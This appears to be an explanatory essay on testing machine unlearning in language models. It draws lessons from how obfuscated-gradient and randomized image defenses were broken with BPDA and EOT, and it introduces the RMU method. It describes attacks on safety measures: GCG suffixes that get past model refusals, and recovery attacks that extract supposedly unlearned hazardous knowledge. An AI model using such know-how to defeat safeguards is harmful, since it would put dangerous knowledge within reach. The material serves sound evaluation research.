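# What Broken Randomized Defenses Teach About Testing Machine Unlearning

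## What an unlearning claim says and how it is tested

Machine unlearning means changing a trained model so that chosen data or knowledge no longer affects it, without retraining it from scratch. Research on it grew largely out of privacy law. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right to have companies erase their personal data. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) recounts that many researchers take that right to cover models trained on the data as well. Others have since proposed unlearning for copyright, to remove a novel from a language model, and for safety, to remove knowledge that would help someone build a weapon.

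A language model is a large mathematical function that takes in text and returns a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). The result depends on the model's weights, billions of adjustable numbers that are set during training. For each batch of training text, a program runs the text through the model and computes the loss, which measures how badly the model predicted each next token. It then computes the gradient, which is how much and in which direction a small change to each weight would alter the loss, and adjusts each weight slightly to lower the loss. Once training ends, the weights stay fixed. The activations, the intermediate numbers that the model's layers compute between input and output, differ with every input. Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a smaller collection of text, and many unlearning methods are a special kind of fine-tuning.

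Training spreads knowledge over many weights and mixes it with other knowledge, as Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026) stress in their survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense*. A fact therefore has no separate entry in the weights that someone could delete, and a change aimed at one fact can affect others.

### Forget set, retain set and retrained model

A developer who wants a model to unlearn something usually starts from two collections of data. The forget set holds what should go. The retain set holds data whose effect should stay. Fan, Wang and colleagues (2027), in *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope*, write the usual objective as

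$$\min_\theta \; \ell_f(\theta; D_f) + \lambda\, \ell_r(\theta; D_r),$$

where $\theta$ stands for the weights, $D_f$ for the forget set and $D_r$ for the retain set. The term $\ell_f$ rewards forgetting, $\ell_r$ rewards keeping the rest intact, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between them. The crudest choice for $\ell_f$ is gradient ascent, which runs training backwards on the forget set: every step raises the loss there.

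An unlearned model is compared with a retrained model, which is trained from the start without the forget set $D_f$. If $A$ is the training procedure and $D$ is all the data, the retrained model is $A(D \setminus D_f)$. Training involves random choices, so retraining twice gives two slightly different models. Under the exact version of the standard, unlearning must therefore produce models with the same distribution as retraining does. Certified unlearning requires only a proven bound on the difference between the two distributions. The field exists because retraining a large model for every request takes far too much compute. For the same reason, there is usually no retrained model to compare with outside small experiments.

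Someone also has to choose the forget set, though most experiments take it as given. A person who wants a model to stop reproducing a song cannot know which documents, quotations and near-duplicates in a trillion-token corpus contribute to the behaviour. Jha, Allouah and colleagues (2026), in *What to Forget in Unlearning?*, found that natural ways of searching for them, such as matching shared words or exact substrings, often produce forget sets whose unlearning suppresses the text only weakly.

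### Three claims under one word

A developer who says that a model has unlearned something may be making one of three claims. The first, about influence, is that the model is as it would have been without certain data. The second, about knowledge, is that the knowledge is gone from the weights, wherever it came from. The third, about access, is only that nobody can obtain the knowledge through the interface people use. Evidence for one of these claims is often poor evidence for another.

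Recent papers object to how the term "unlearning" is used but disagree on what it should mean. *Position: The Term "Machine Unlearning" Is Overused in LLMs* (2026) argues for a formal definition that excludes refusals and overwritten answers, and warns that a method built to block disclosure can pass the usual forget-set tests while the training influence remains. *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (2026) proposes "untraining" for removing the influence of specific examples and reserves "unlearning" for removing the whole body of material from which those examples come. *SoK: Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2025) separates methods intended to remove knowledge from those intended to suppress it. Suppression methods may act on the prompt, the activations or the output scores.

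If the knowledge is gone from the weights, an attacker cannot get it from the model without supplying it again. But an attacker's failure to get it does not show that it is gone. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2026) gives a theoretical reason: changes to the decoder, the last stage that turns activations into words, can leave very little of the information visible at the output, while a lower bound on how much the activations still carry depends only on the rest of the network. *Suppression or Deletion* (2026) provides experimental support from image classifiers. It took 12 unlearning methods, located middle-layer features that belonged to the supposedly forgotten class, and strengthened them while the model ran. For most methods, much of the lost recognition came back, which means that knowledge had been hidden but was still in the weights.

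### One fact in two places

The claim about influence does not imply the claims about knowledge and access. Suppose a publisher demands the removal of a biography that gives its subject's birthplace, while an encyclopedia article that also gives the birthplace stays in the training data. If the developer fully retrains the model without the biography, the claim about influence is true by construction, but the model still gives the birthplace when asked, so the claims about knowledge and access are both false. If the developer instead puts a filter in front of the old model, the claim about access might hold for as long as the filter does, but everything the model learned from the biography is still in the weights. If the developer erases the birthplace altogether, the resulting model differs from the retrained one, which would have known it.

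The purpose of unlearning determines which of these outcomes counts as a success. If the claim is about one person's or one publisher's documents, the unlearned model should answer as the retrained model does. *DUSK* (2025), a benchmark for this case, tests whether a method keeps facts that other documents still support and removes those unique to the deleted document. For knowledge of weapons, the retrained model is not a safe standard, because a paper left in the training data may contain the same information as the deleted one.

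This situation is common in practice. MUSE, a benchmark by Lee, Huang and colleagues (2024), includes a task in which the forget set is the Harry Potter novels and the retain set is pages from a fan wiki about them. On questions about the novels, a model trained on both sets scored 59.4, and the model trained without the novels scored 28.9. The measure counts overlap in wording with a reference answer, so part of the 28.9 may not reflect knowledge, but the result still shows that zero is the wrong target for a claim about influence. Plain gradient ascent reached 0.0, but it wrecked the model, which also scored 0.0 on the retain set. An attacker who raised an unlearned model's score to 28.9 would only have matched the model trained without the novels.

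A model retrained without a text can still reproduce it word for word. For *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* (2025), researchers collected sequences that a model could complete exactly, filtered them out of the data and trained new models of up to 2.8 billion weights from scratch. The new models still completed some of the sequences, either because close variants had passed the filter or because the text was easy to predict. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) reports the same effect in a different model with about a billion weights. Bogen and colleagues add that a model that has learned how phone numbers look may produce a particular number even when no data containing it remains.

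### Attacks and attackers

Researchers can test claims about knowledge and access by trying to extract the knowledge. A recovery attack is any procedure that extracts it, whether through prompts, activations or changes to the weights. The methods and standards for judging such attempts come largely from older work on image classifiers.

An adversarial example is an input that someone has designed to make a model err, typically a photograph with changes too small to alter what it shows. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, give the usual definition: for an original $x$, a changed input $x'$ qualifies if its distance from $x$ is at most some small $\epsilon$ and the model misclassifies it. For images the bound often limits how far any single pixel may move. The standard way to look for such inputs is projected gradient descent (PGD). It uses the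 gradient as training does, but holds the weights still and changes the pixels, and it tries to raise the loss. With a per-pixel bound one step is

$$x_{t+1} = \Pi_\epsilon\big(x_t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(f(x_t), y))\big).$$

Here $f$ is the model, $y$ the true label, $L$ the loss and $\alpha$ the step size. The projection $\Pi_\epsilon$ brings the image back within the permitted distance whenever a step moves it too far. After tens of steps, an undefended classifier usually mislabels the image.

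Random testing is a poor substitute for such a search. Carlini and colleagues point out that if a system fails once in a billion cases, a million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of finding a failure, whereas an attacker looks for one deliberately. But PGD depends on useful gradients. Some defenses have obfuscated gradients, which are useless to the attacker but leave the weakness in place, so PGD fails even though adversarial examples still exist.

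A threat model describes what the attacker wants, knows, can access and can change. A white-box attacker has the model's weights and internals, while a black-box attacker sees only its inputs and outputs. In either case, security researchers conventionally assume that the attacker knows how the defense works. The defender may keep a small secret, such as random numbers drawn afresh for each query, provided that their distribution is public. A single random vector added to every output is a bad secret because an attacker can recover it by subtracting the expected output from the observed one. An adaptive attack is designed after the defense is fully specified, using knowledge of how the defense works. Carlini and colleagues consider tests without adaptive attacks to be "of very limited utility", since the settings of existing attacks were chosen for earlier defenses.

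For unlearning, the threat model matters most to claims about access, which mean little without specifying who has access and how. It does less to limit claims about knowledge. If a developer says that the weights no longer contain something, a white-box attack that finds it there refutes the claim, even if ordinary users never see the weights. In *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024) use white-box access to attack a method designed only for black-box attackers. They justify this by arguing that the question is what remains in the weights.

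### The benchmarks

Much of the evidence on safety comes from the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), which Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) introduced in *The WMDP Benchmark*. It consists of four-option multiple-choice questions on precursors and neighbours of dangerous knowledge, so guessing scores 25%. The parts that matter for unlearning are 1,273 questions on biology and 1,987 on cybersecurity; a smaller set covers chemistry. The unlearning method uses related documents, not the questions themselves. The model learned the knowledge in its original training, and there is no retrained model to compare it with, so researchers check whether its WMDP score falls towards chance while its scores on general knowledge hold up.

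Łucki and colleagues measured such a fall in a model with seven billion weights. Its accuracy on the biology questions dropped from 64.4% to 29.9% after treatment with RMU, a method that disrupts the model's activations on hazardous text. With 1,273 questions, guessing would score within about 2.5 points of 25% in 95% of cases, so 29.9% is a little better than guessing. The difference may not reflect remaining biology knowledge, since the wording of the options can give answers away. Fan and colleagues compared multiple-choice questions with open questions, which the model answers in its own words, and concluded that multiple-choice accuracy often overstates the success of unlearning.

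TOFU, by Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024), trades realism for control by using 200 fictitious authors, with 20 questions and answers about each. Researchers fine-tune a model on all of them and then try to make it unlearn 1%, 5% or 10%, which is 2, 10 or 20 authors. Because the authors do not exist, researchers can make a proper comparison model with little compute by fine-tuning the same base model on the rest. For each question, the test of forgetting computes the probability that a model gives to wrong answers relative to a paraphrase of the right one. It then checks whether the distribution of these ratios differs between the unlearned model and the comparison model. This is a test of influence, but the comparison model is still not ignorant of the target answers. *Scalable and Robust LLM Unlearning by Correcting Responses with Retrieved Exclusions* (2025) reports that it gives a considerable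 share of them, perhaps because the invented authors resemble one another.

MUSE has a news task beside the Harry Potter one, built from BBC articles published after August 2023, and it also supplies a retrained model, fine-tuned on the retain set alone. Besides question answering and verbatim copying, it tests whether an outsider can tell that the forget set was ever in the training data. A method can fail this test by suppressing the forget set too strongly, because text to which the model assigns abnormally low probability stands out from text it was never trained on. Both MUSE and TOFU must fine-tune the model on the material before a method can unlearn it, and Fan and colleagues object that this step already damages the model's general abilities. *BLUR* (2025) reports that methods that look highly effective when forget and retain questions come separately can fail when one prompt combines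 the two.

A good score on any of these benchmarks may only mean that the test was too weak to detect what the model still knows. TOFU, for example, measures forgetting with a p-value. A high p-value means that the test found no difference between the two models, but an insensitive test could miss a real difference. This problem is worse when the test is an attack. Li and colleagues attacked a model of 34 billion weights that they had treated with the method now known as RMU. They used GCG, a program that uses gradients to search for a string of characters that makes the model answer when added to a prompt. For two hazardous questions, GCG overcame the original model's refusals and got the answer in fewer than 50 steps. The unlearned model was still producing gibberish after 2,500 steps, and they took this as a sign that the unlearning would withstand attacks.

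The search would have failed and produced the same gibberish whether the knowledge was gone or was still there but the disrupted activations left GCG without a usable gradient. GCG's quick success on the original model does not rule out the second explanation, because it shows that GCG can get past a refusal, which is a different obstacle. We cannot tell from the score alone whether an attack failed because the knowledge is gone or because the attack was weak.

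## Obfuscated gradients and the breaking of randomized image defenses

Researchers who tested image classifiers had met the same ambiguity years earlier. PGD kept failing against new defenses, and the accuracy figures did not show why. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine recent defenses and built new attacks for those that seemed to resist PGD only because they hid useful gradients from it. In most cases, the new attacks found adversarial examples that PGD had missed.

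### How a defense can spoil the gradient

The older term "gradient masking" covers any defense that leaves an attacker without useful gradients, including models whose training made their gradients misleading. Athalye and colleagues reserve "obfuscated gradients" for defenses whose design has this effect, intentionally or not. They distinguish three kinds by cause: shattered, stochastic, and vanishing or exploding gradients.

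Shattered gradients are missing or wrong, usually because the defense contains an operation with no useful derivative. Suppose a defense rounds every pixel to one of eight brightness levels. A tiny change to a pixel almost never alters the rounded value, so the derivative is zero nearly everywhere and PGD has no direction to follow. But a slightly larger change can alter the rounded value and fool the classifier.

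The remedy is backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). The attacker runs the image through the real defense, but puts a smooth stand-in in place of the troublesome operation when computing the gradient. If the defense is a preprocessor $g$ whose output resembles its input, the simplest stand-in is the identity function, whose derivative is 1. This gives

$$\nabla_x f(g(x))\big|_{x=\hat{x}} \approx \nabla_x f(x)\big|_{x=g(\hat{x})}.$$

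The attacker computes the classifier's ordinary gradient at the processed image $g(\hat{x})$ and uses it to change the unprocessed image $\hat{x}$. Each step is slightly inaccurate, so the attack usually needs more steps. The forward pass still has to use the real defense. When Athalye and colleagues used the stand-in in both the forward and backward passes, the attack became many times weaker or failed.

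Thermometer encoding, one of the nine defenses, turns each pixel value into a row of ones and zeros, so that with ten levels 0.66 becomes 1111110000. Its designers wrote a special attack for such inputs, which reduced the classifier's accuracy to 50% when each pixel could change by up to 0.031 on a scale from 0 to 1. A BPDA attack that used a sloping ramp in place of each hard step reduced accuracy to 1% at half that limit and to 0% at the full limit.

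Vanishing and exploding gradients come from defenses that repeat a computation many times, feeding each output back in as the next input. The chain rule multiplies the derivatives of all the rounds. If each of 100 rounds contributes a factor of 0.9, the product is about 0.00003; if each contributes 1.1, it is almost 14,000. Neither is much use to PGD. An attacker can get around this by reparameterization. Suppose the loop $g$ moves any image to a nearby image of some special type, such as one that a particular image generator could have produced. The attacker looks for a differentiable function $h$ whose outputs are already of that type, so that $g(h(z)) = h(z)$ for every $z$. The attacker then searches over $z$ instead of pixels and needs only the gradient of $f(h(z))$, without differentiating through the loop.

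Stochastic gradients arise when a defense randomly alters the image or the network in a new way for each query. The gradient from one run applies only to that run's alteration, and an attacker may need to change the image differently on the next run.

### Expectation over transformation

The remedy for stochastic gradients is expectation over transformation (EOT). Suppose a defense applies a transformation $t$, drawn from a distribution $T$, before the classifier $f$ processes the image. The attacker knows $T$ but cannot know the next draw, and therefore tries to raise the average loss over all draws,

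$$J(x) = \mathbb{E}_{t\sim T}\big[L(f(t(x)), y)\big].$$

If there are finitely many transformations $t_i$ with probabilities $p_i$, this average is a weighted sum. The derivative of a sum is the sum of the derivatives, so

$$\nabla_x J(x) = \sum_i p_i\, \nabla_x L(f(t_i(x)), y) = \mathbb{E}_{t\sim T}\big[\nabla_x L(f(t(x)), y)\big].$$

The gradient of the expectation equals the expectation of the gradient if the probabilities do not depend on $x$ and, for continuous distributions, the functions are smooth enough. The attacker can estimate the expected gradient by drawing $n$ transformations, computing a gradient for each and taking the mean.

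How many draws this takes depends on the noise. For example, if a pixel's true gradient is 0.1 and each draw adds normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 1, the mean of $n$ draws has a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{n}$. PGD with a per-pixel bound uses only the sign of the gradient, and the mean has the right sign with probability $\Phi(0.1\sqrt{n})$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. This probability is 54% with one draw, 84% with 100, and 98% with 400. It does not depend on how many transformations the defense could have drawn.

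### Nine defenses from one conference

Athalye and colleagues examined nine defenses from papers accepted at the 2018 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), choosing those that claimed robustness against white-box attackers without a mathematical proof. Seven of the nine relied on obfuscated gradients. The new attacks broke six of these completely and one partly, always within the threat model that the defense's designers had set.

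| Defense | Kind of obfuscation | Test images | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | Shattered | CIFAR-10 | 0% |
| Detection by local intrinsic dimensionality | Shattered | CIFAR-10 | 5% |
| Input transformations | Shattered and stochastic | ImageNet | 0% |
| Stochastic activation pruning | Stochastic | CIFAR-10 | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | Stochastic | ImageNet | 0% |
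| PixelDefend | Vanishing or exploding | CIFAR-10 | 9% |
| Defense-GAN | Vanishing or exploding | MNIST | 55% |
| Adversarial training | None | CIFAR-10 | 47% |
| Cascade adversarial training | None | CIFAR-10 | 15% |

CIFAR-10 consists of small photographs in ten classes, ImageNet of larger ones in a thousand classes, and MNIST of handwritten digits. The rows do not form a ranking because the datasets and the permitted changes differ. For example, the 15% for cascade adversarial training was measured with changes half as large as those in the other CIFAR-10 tests.

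Defense-GAN, which was only partially broken, replaces each image with the closest one that an image generator can produce. Athalye and colleagues found adversarial examples among the generator's own images. A perfect version of the defense would return these unchanged and would therefore have 0% accuracy. The real version searches imperfectly for the closest image and alters the examples in the process. This flaw accounts for the protection that remained when the researchers resorted to a BPDA attack, which succeeded only 45% of the time.

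### The three randomized defenses

Random resizing and padding had the best credentials of the randomized defenses, as an entry combining it with adversarial training came second among 107 teams in a 2017 competition. In *Mitigating Adversarial Effects Through Randomization* (2017), Xie, Zhang and colleagues enlarged each 299×299-pixel image to a random size of up to 330×330 and placed it at a random position in a 331×331 frame, which allows 12,528 different patterns. They tested the defense against attackers who did not know about the random step, attackers who knew about it and prepared for one fixed pattern, and attackers who prepared for a small fixed set of patterns. The last attack was the strongest and left one classifier with 32.8% accuracy. They also considered an attack on all the patterns at once, but dismissed it as "computationally impossible" and added that it "may not even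 converge".

That objection doesn't hold, because an attacker using EOT needs only a sample of the patterns, drawn afresh at each step, rather than all of them. Athalye and colleagues used EOT to reduce the 32.8% to 0.0%. They counted an attack as successful only if the classifier was wrong on all ten runs, and they could choose in advance which wrong label it would give. They thought the earlier attack had overfitted to its fixed set of patterns.

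The original results already suggested a problem. On adversarial images made using the undefended network, the randomized classifier kept 96.9% accuracy against a strong iterative attack but only 52.4% against a crude attack that takes a single large step. The comparison is imperfect because the iterative attack looks for the smallest change that works, and shifting the image slightly easily undoes such a change. Still, the gap suggests that the 96.9% had as much to do with the attack as with the defense.

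In *Countering Adversarial Images using Input Transformations*, Guo, Rana and colleagues (2017) tested five ways to process an image before classification. The three simple methods were cropping and rescaling, reducing the number of colour levels, and JPEG compression. The other two rebuild the image. One drops pixels at random and fills the gaps as smoothly as possible, and the other, image quilting, assembles the picture from small patches of clean photographs. Guo and colleagues attributed the strength of these last two to their "non-differentiable nature" and "inherent randomness", which are two of the three kinds of obfuscation. The best defenses kept more than 60% accuracy against attackers who did not know which defense they faced. Athalye and colleagues reduced accuracy to 0% by using EOT against random cropping, BPDA against colour reduction and JPEG compression, and both against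 the methods that rebuild the image.

*Stochastic Activation Pruning for Robust Adversarial Defense* (2018) describes stochastic activation pruning (SAP), which randomly sets some of a trained network's activations to zero while it runs. SAP is less likely to remove large activations, and it scales up the remaining ones to compensate. Its designers tested it only with attacks that take a single step along the gradient, which is a poor test of a randomized network when the gradient comes from a single random draw. Athalye and colleagues averaged ten gradients at each step of their attack and reported 0% accuracy.

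Two years later the first designer of SAP and one of its attackers jointly corrected this result. Dhillon and Carlini (2020), in *Erratum Concerning the Obfuscated Gradients Attack on Stochastic Activation Pruning*, explain that SAP should average its output over many runs, a step that the attackers' re-implementation had left out. To keep its accuracy on ordinary images at about 83%, they had then set the pruning far too weak. Against a correct version the ten-gradient attack mostly failed: even after 10,000 steps it produced the label the attacker wanted for fewer than half of the images. (SAP's pruning probabilities also depend on the input, so the exchange of gradient and expectation is not exact for it. Whether that contributed to the failure is unclear.)

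SAP was not robust after all. Dhillon and Carlini generated adversarial images on the undefended network and tested them on the defended one, where 70% worked. An attacker who ignores the defense should not do better than one who takes it into account, so the gradients had to be at fault. They then kept the random pruning in the forward pass but left it out when computing gradients, which is a form of BPDA, and accuracy dropped to 0.1%. This supported the original conclusion that SAP was broken, although the original evidence was wrong. They found the error only because both teams had published their code, and they warn against treating BPDA as a "magic black-box", since in many cases it makes an attack worse.

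### Why adversarial training survived

Adversarial training does not interfere with the gradient. During training, a program runs PGD against the current model and then adjusts the weights so that the model classifies the resulting images correctly:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L(f_\theta(x+\delta), y)\Big].$$

The inner maximum is the attack and the outer minimum is the training. PGD still works on the trained model, which misclassifies more than half of the images under attack (47% accuracy). But the 47% matched the designers' claim, and they had already run the checks that would have exposed obfuscated gradients. The defense also held up in later testing, when *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses* (Sitawarin, Golan-Strieb and Wagner, 2022) attacked a CIFAR-10 model trained this way and it kept 45.3%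 accuracy.

Adversarial training takes a lot of compute on large datasets, and a model trained against one type of change gains little protection against others. The protection also depends on the strength of the attack used in training. The thermometer encoding paper reported 80% accuracy after combining its defense with adversarial training against its own weak attack. Athalye and colleagues reduced that to 30%, which is lower than adversarial training achieves alone.

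### Five warning signs

From these cases Athalye and colleagues drew up a list of symptoms. In their wording, with the reasoning behind each, they are:

1. "One-step attacks perform better than iterative attacks." An attacker who can take many steps could always stop after one, so a worse result suggests that the search got stuck.
2. "Black-box attacks are better than white-box attacks." A white-box attacker can do everything that a black-box attacker can, and should therefore do at least as well.
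3. "Unbounded attacks do not reach 100% success." If the attacker may change the image without limit, no classifier can hold out, and an attack that still fails is faulty.
4. "Random sampling finds adversarial examples." If blind trials within the permitted distance, say 100,000 of them, find an adversarial example that the gradient search missed, the gradient search is not working.
5. "Increasing distortion bound does not increase success." More freedom for the attacker should mean more successes.

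Thermometer encoding showed the second sign before anyone had broken it. Adversarial images made on a different model reduced the adversarially trained version's accuracy to 67%, while the supposedly stronger white-box attack left it at 80%. "Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security" cautions that the list of signs may not catch every case.

Four of the five signs involve comparing two attacks to see whether the more powerful one does better, and that comparison makes sense for unlearning too. The third is harder to apply to unlearning because it relies on knowing in advance that an unlimited attack must succeed. That is true for an image classifier, since the attacker can swap the picture for another, but even an unlimited recovery attack on an unlearned model ought to fail if the knowledge is gone.

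### When averaging is not enough

After 2018, designers of randomized defenses responded by adding more randomness. The best known result was Barrage of Random Transforms (BaRT), published in 2019, which applies a random selection of image transformations in random order, each with random settings. BaRT appeared far more robust than adversarial training even when its designers tested it with EOT and BPDA, and that result stood for three years.

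Sitawarin and colleagues first examined the BPDA part of that test. BaRT's designers had trained a small neural network to imitate each transformation and had taken gradients through the imitations. On Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, this attack left a re-implementation of BaRT with 52% accuracy. Accuracy fell to 25% when the attack used exact gradients for every transformation that had them and imitations only for the rest. Even treating every transformation as the identity made a stronger attack than the imitations, leaving 36% accuracy. One reason was that the imitating network could move image content by only about ten pixels, so it could not reproduce a crop. An evaluation can thus include a recognized adaptive attack and still be weak.

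To test EOT itself, they then restricted the defense to transformations with usable gradients and tuned its settings to make it as robust as they could. It classified 89.0% of unaltered Imagenette images correctly. A standard EOT attack reduced this to 70.8%, which looks like a strong defense, but their own attack reduced it to 6.3%.

What separated the two attacks was mainly the variance of the gradient estimates. For a smooth and convex problem, the error left after $T$ steps of gradient search is of the order of

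$$\frac{1}{T} + \frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{T}},$$

where $\sigma^2$ bounds the variance of each estimate. When $\sigma$ is large the second term dominates, and cutting the error to a tenth takes a hundred times as many steps. Attacking a neural network is not a convex problem, so the formula is only a guide, but in their experiments the attacks with less variable gradients were indeed the stronger ones.

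Standard EOT computes a loss for each draw and averages the losses. Sitawarin and colleagues made three changes. They averaged the classifier's raw scores over the draws instead, and used the gap between the highest-scoring wrong class and the right class as the loss. They gave more weight to the part of the gradient that passes through the network's shortcut connections. They also added momentum, which carries part of each earlier step into the next to smooth out the noise. Momentum alone brought accuracy down to 23%, and the other two changes without momentum brought it down to 51%. On CIFAR-10 the new attack gained much less over standard EOT (29.9% against 33.8%), so standard EOT is not always a poor test. But an evaluator who saw only the 70.8% result could not have known whether standard EOT was a poor test in that case.

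AutoAttack, a widely used set of four attacks, did worse still, leaving 85.5% accuracy on Imagenette even when combined with EOT. Its attacks usually stop as soon as the classifier makes one error, which is sensible against a deterministic model, but a randomized model's single error may be due to chance. A year after BaRT was broken, *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2023), a textbook that explains EOT clearly, still presented it as one of the best defenses.

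### Why the randomness protected so little

Gao, Shumailov and colleagues (2022), in *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses*, tested whether EOT had been necessary, which earlier attackers had not done. They took five randomized defenses that other researchers had broken with EOT and attacked them again with ordinary PGD, using one draw per step. PGD succeeded on 96% to 100% of the images. Against random resizing and padding, it needed 200 gradient computations, where the EOT attack had used 30,000. The SAP result (100%) deserves some caution because, unlike the other four, it may come from the weakened version of the defense in the earlier attackers' code, which they reused.

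This is because taking many small steps also averages out the noise. For the pixel whose gradient has the right sign only 54% of the time, 1,000 steps of equal size will include about 540 in the right direction and 460 in the wrong one, if the true gradient stays the same. The net movement is about 80 steps the right way, with a standard deviation of about 32, so the pixel ends up on the correct side more than 99% of the time. This works as long as the noise is moderate. When Gao and colleagues added heavy random noise to each image, 100 steps with ten draws each succeeded on 40.3% of images, while 1,000 steps with one draw each succeeded on 34.8%, for the same amount of computation. This reconciles their finding with that of Sitawarin and colleagues, because the early defenses could be broken without EOT, and EOT alone was not enough to break the later ones.

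More randomness might therefore seem to be the way forward, but it has a price. A classifier that has never met heavily transformed images does badly on them, so designers train it on transformed images. The better this works, the closer the classifier comes to invariance, which means giving the same answer whatever the draw:

$$F(t_\theta(x)) = F(x) \quad \text{for all } \theta \text{ and } x.$$

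Here $\theta$ stands for the random settings of the transformation. A perfectly invariant classifier behaves as if the transformation were not there, so an attacker can ignore it.

Gao and colleagues prove this trade-off for a toy problem with two equally common classes, labeled $+1$ and $-1$. Each data point is a single number drawn from a normal distribution with variance 1 around its label. The undefended classifier predicts the label from the number's sign. The defense adds a random number with mean 1 and variance $\sigma^2$, and the attacker may shift each point by $\epsilon$. For $\sigma = 1$ and $\epsilon = 0.5$, their formulas give the following:

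| Classifier | Correct without attack | Share of those that survive the attack | Correct under attack, of all points |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defense | 84.1% | 82.2% | 69.1% |
| Random number added | 71.1% | 85.7% | 60.9% |
| Same, classifier retrained | 76.0% | 83.9% | 63.8% |
| Same, majority vote over many draws | 84.1% | 82.2% | 69.1% |

Papers often report robustness as in the third column, counting only the points that the classifier got right before the attack. By that measure the random number helps, though the benefit shrinks as retraining and voting repair the classifier's ordinary accuracy. The last column counts all points, and in this example the defense never raises the share that the classifier gets right under attack. The defense makes the classifier get the most easily attacked points wrong even without an attack, so the third column excludes them.

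Gao and colleagues saw the same thing with real images when they trained an Imagenette classifier on BaRT's transformations. Before this training, the defense gave some protection but considerably reduced accuracy. Afterwards, accuracy rose above 90%, and attacks succeeded nearly every time. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), which broke thirteen further defenses, had already reported that randomness rarely helps unless there is a principled reason for it. Gao and colleagues make an exception for randomized smoothing, which uses noise to prove a bound.

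Randomness makes an attacker work harder. In *On the Security of Randomized Defenses Against Adversarial Samples*, Sharad, Truong and colleagues (2018) attacked several defenses using 100 ImageNet images. Without randomness, fewer than 20 steps raised the probability of the attacker's chosen label to 0.8. With the most resistant randomized defense, about 140 steps raised it only to 0.6, and the changes to the image had to be larger. Sharad and colleagues think this could matter where an attacker has to act in real time. Athalye and colleagues would not count it as robustness, because an attack can still succeed if it takes ten seconds instead of one, and 140 steps is very few by their standards. The extra steps matter more to a black-box attacker who can make few queries, though repeated queries also let an attacker average the noise away.

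### Known odds and secret keys

For all these attacks it is enough to know the distribution of the random numbers, because the distribution determines how the defense behaves on average. *Stochastic Security* (2020) makes this explicit by treating a randomized defense as the classifier

$$F(x) = \mathbb{E}_{T(x)}\big[f(T(x))\big],$$

where $T(x)$ is the randomly transformed image. Although $T(x)$ is random, $F$ is an ordinary deterministic function, with adversarial examples that stay put from one query to the next. Fresh draws do not move them.

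With a secret key, the defender draws the randomness once and reuses it for every image. EOT helps the attacker much less here, because averaging over all possible keys targets a mixture of models instead of the one the defender runs. *Block-wise Image Transformation with Secret Key for Adversarially Robust Defense* (2020) describes a scheme in which the key determines how the defense scrambles the image. The result looks so unlike the original that the identity function is no longer a usable stand-in for BPDA. The attacker can try to estimate the key, or train a substitute model with a different key and hope that adversarial images made on it also fool the defended model.

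Cryptographers accept this kind of secret. *The Taboo Trap* (2018) cites Auguste Kerckhoffs's 1883 principle that a system should stay secure even if everything about it except the key becomes public, and proposes changing the key once attackers have adapted. But the key has to remain out of reach. *Bridging machine learning and cryptography in defence against adversarial attacks* (2018) therefore assumes an attacker who sees the classifier's outputs but none of its internal variables, and concedes that keeping a key secret may not be easy. In unlearning, a key can support a claim about access but not a claim that the weights no longer contain something, because a white-box test of that second claim has to include whatever the defender drew at random and then stored or trained into the model.

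## Fixed random targets inside a language model: the case of RMU

Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU) contains randomness of this last sort, which the developer draws once and trains into the model. Li and colleagues designed it to fine-tune a model until hazardous text produces much the same meaningless activations whatever the text is about. The loss has a forgetting term and a retaining term:

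$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D_f}\Big[\frac{1}{n_x}\sum_{t\in x}\|h_\theta(t) - c\,u\|^2\Big] + \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D_r}\Big[\frac{1}{n_x}\sum_{t\in x}\|h_\theta(t) - h_0(t)\|^2\Big].$$

Here $h_\theta(t)$ is the activations at one chosen layer when the model processes token $t$, $h_0(t)$ is the same activations in the original model, and $n_x$ is the number of tokens in the text. The first term pushes the activations for the forget set towards $cu$, where $u$ is a random vector of length 1 and $c$ sets the length of the target. The second term penalizes any change in the activations for the retain set, and $\alpha$ sets its weight. A common setting for a model with 32 layers uses the activations at layer 7, changes weights only in layers 5 to 7, and sets $c = 6.5$ and $\alpha = 1200$. The upper layers are unchanged, but they now receive meaningless activations when the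 text is hazardous.

To obtain $u$, the developer draws each entry uniformly between 0 and 1 and rescales the result to length 1. Because no entry is negative, independent draws point in similar directions. In a space of thousands of dimensions, two draws are only about 41 degrees apart, while two directions chosen without that restriction would be almost at right angles.

In the first version of their paper, Li and colleagues called the method CUT. Its target was the original model's activations for the hazardous text plus a vector meant to represent ignorance, computed as the difference between the activations for a prompt about a novice and those for a prompt about an expert. RMU replaced the whole target with the random vector alone.

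The developer keeps the same $u$ throughout fine-tuning, and the finished model draws no random numbers when it computes its activations. The same prompt therefore always gives the same gradient, so an attacker gains nothing by averaging gradients with EOT. RMU more closely resembles the image defenses that cause vanishing gradients, though in RMU a single factor in the chain rule may bring the product close to zero, rather than a long loop of factors.

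### How a treated model behaves

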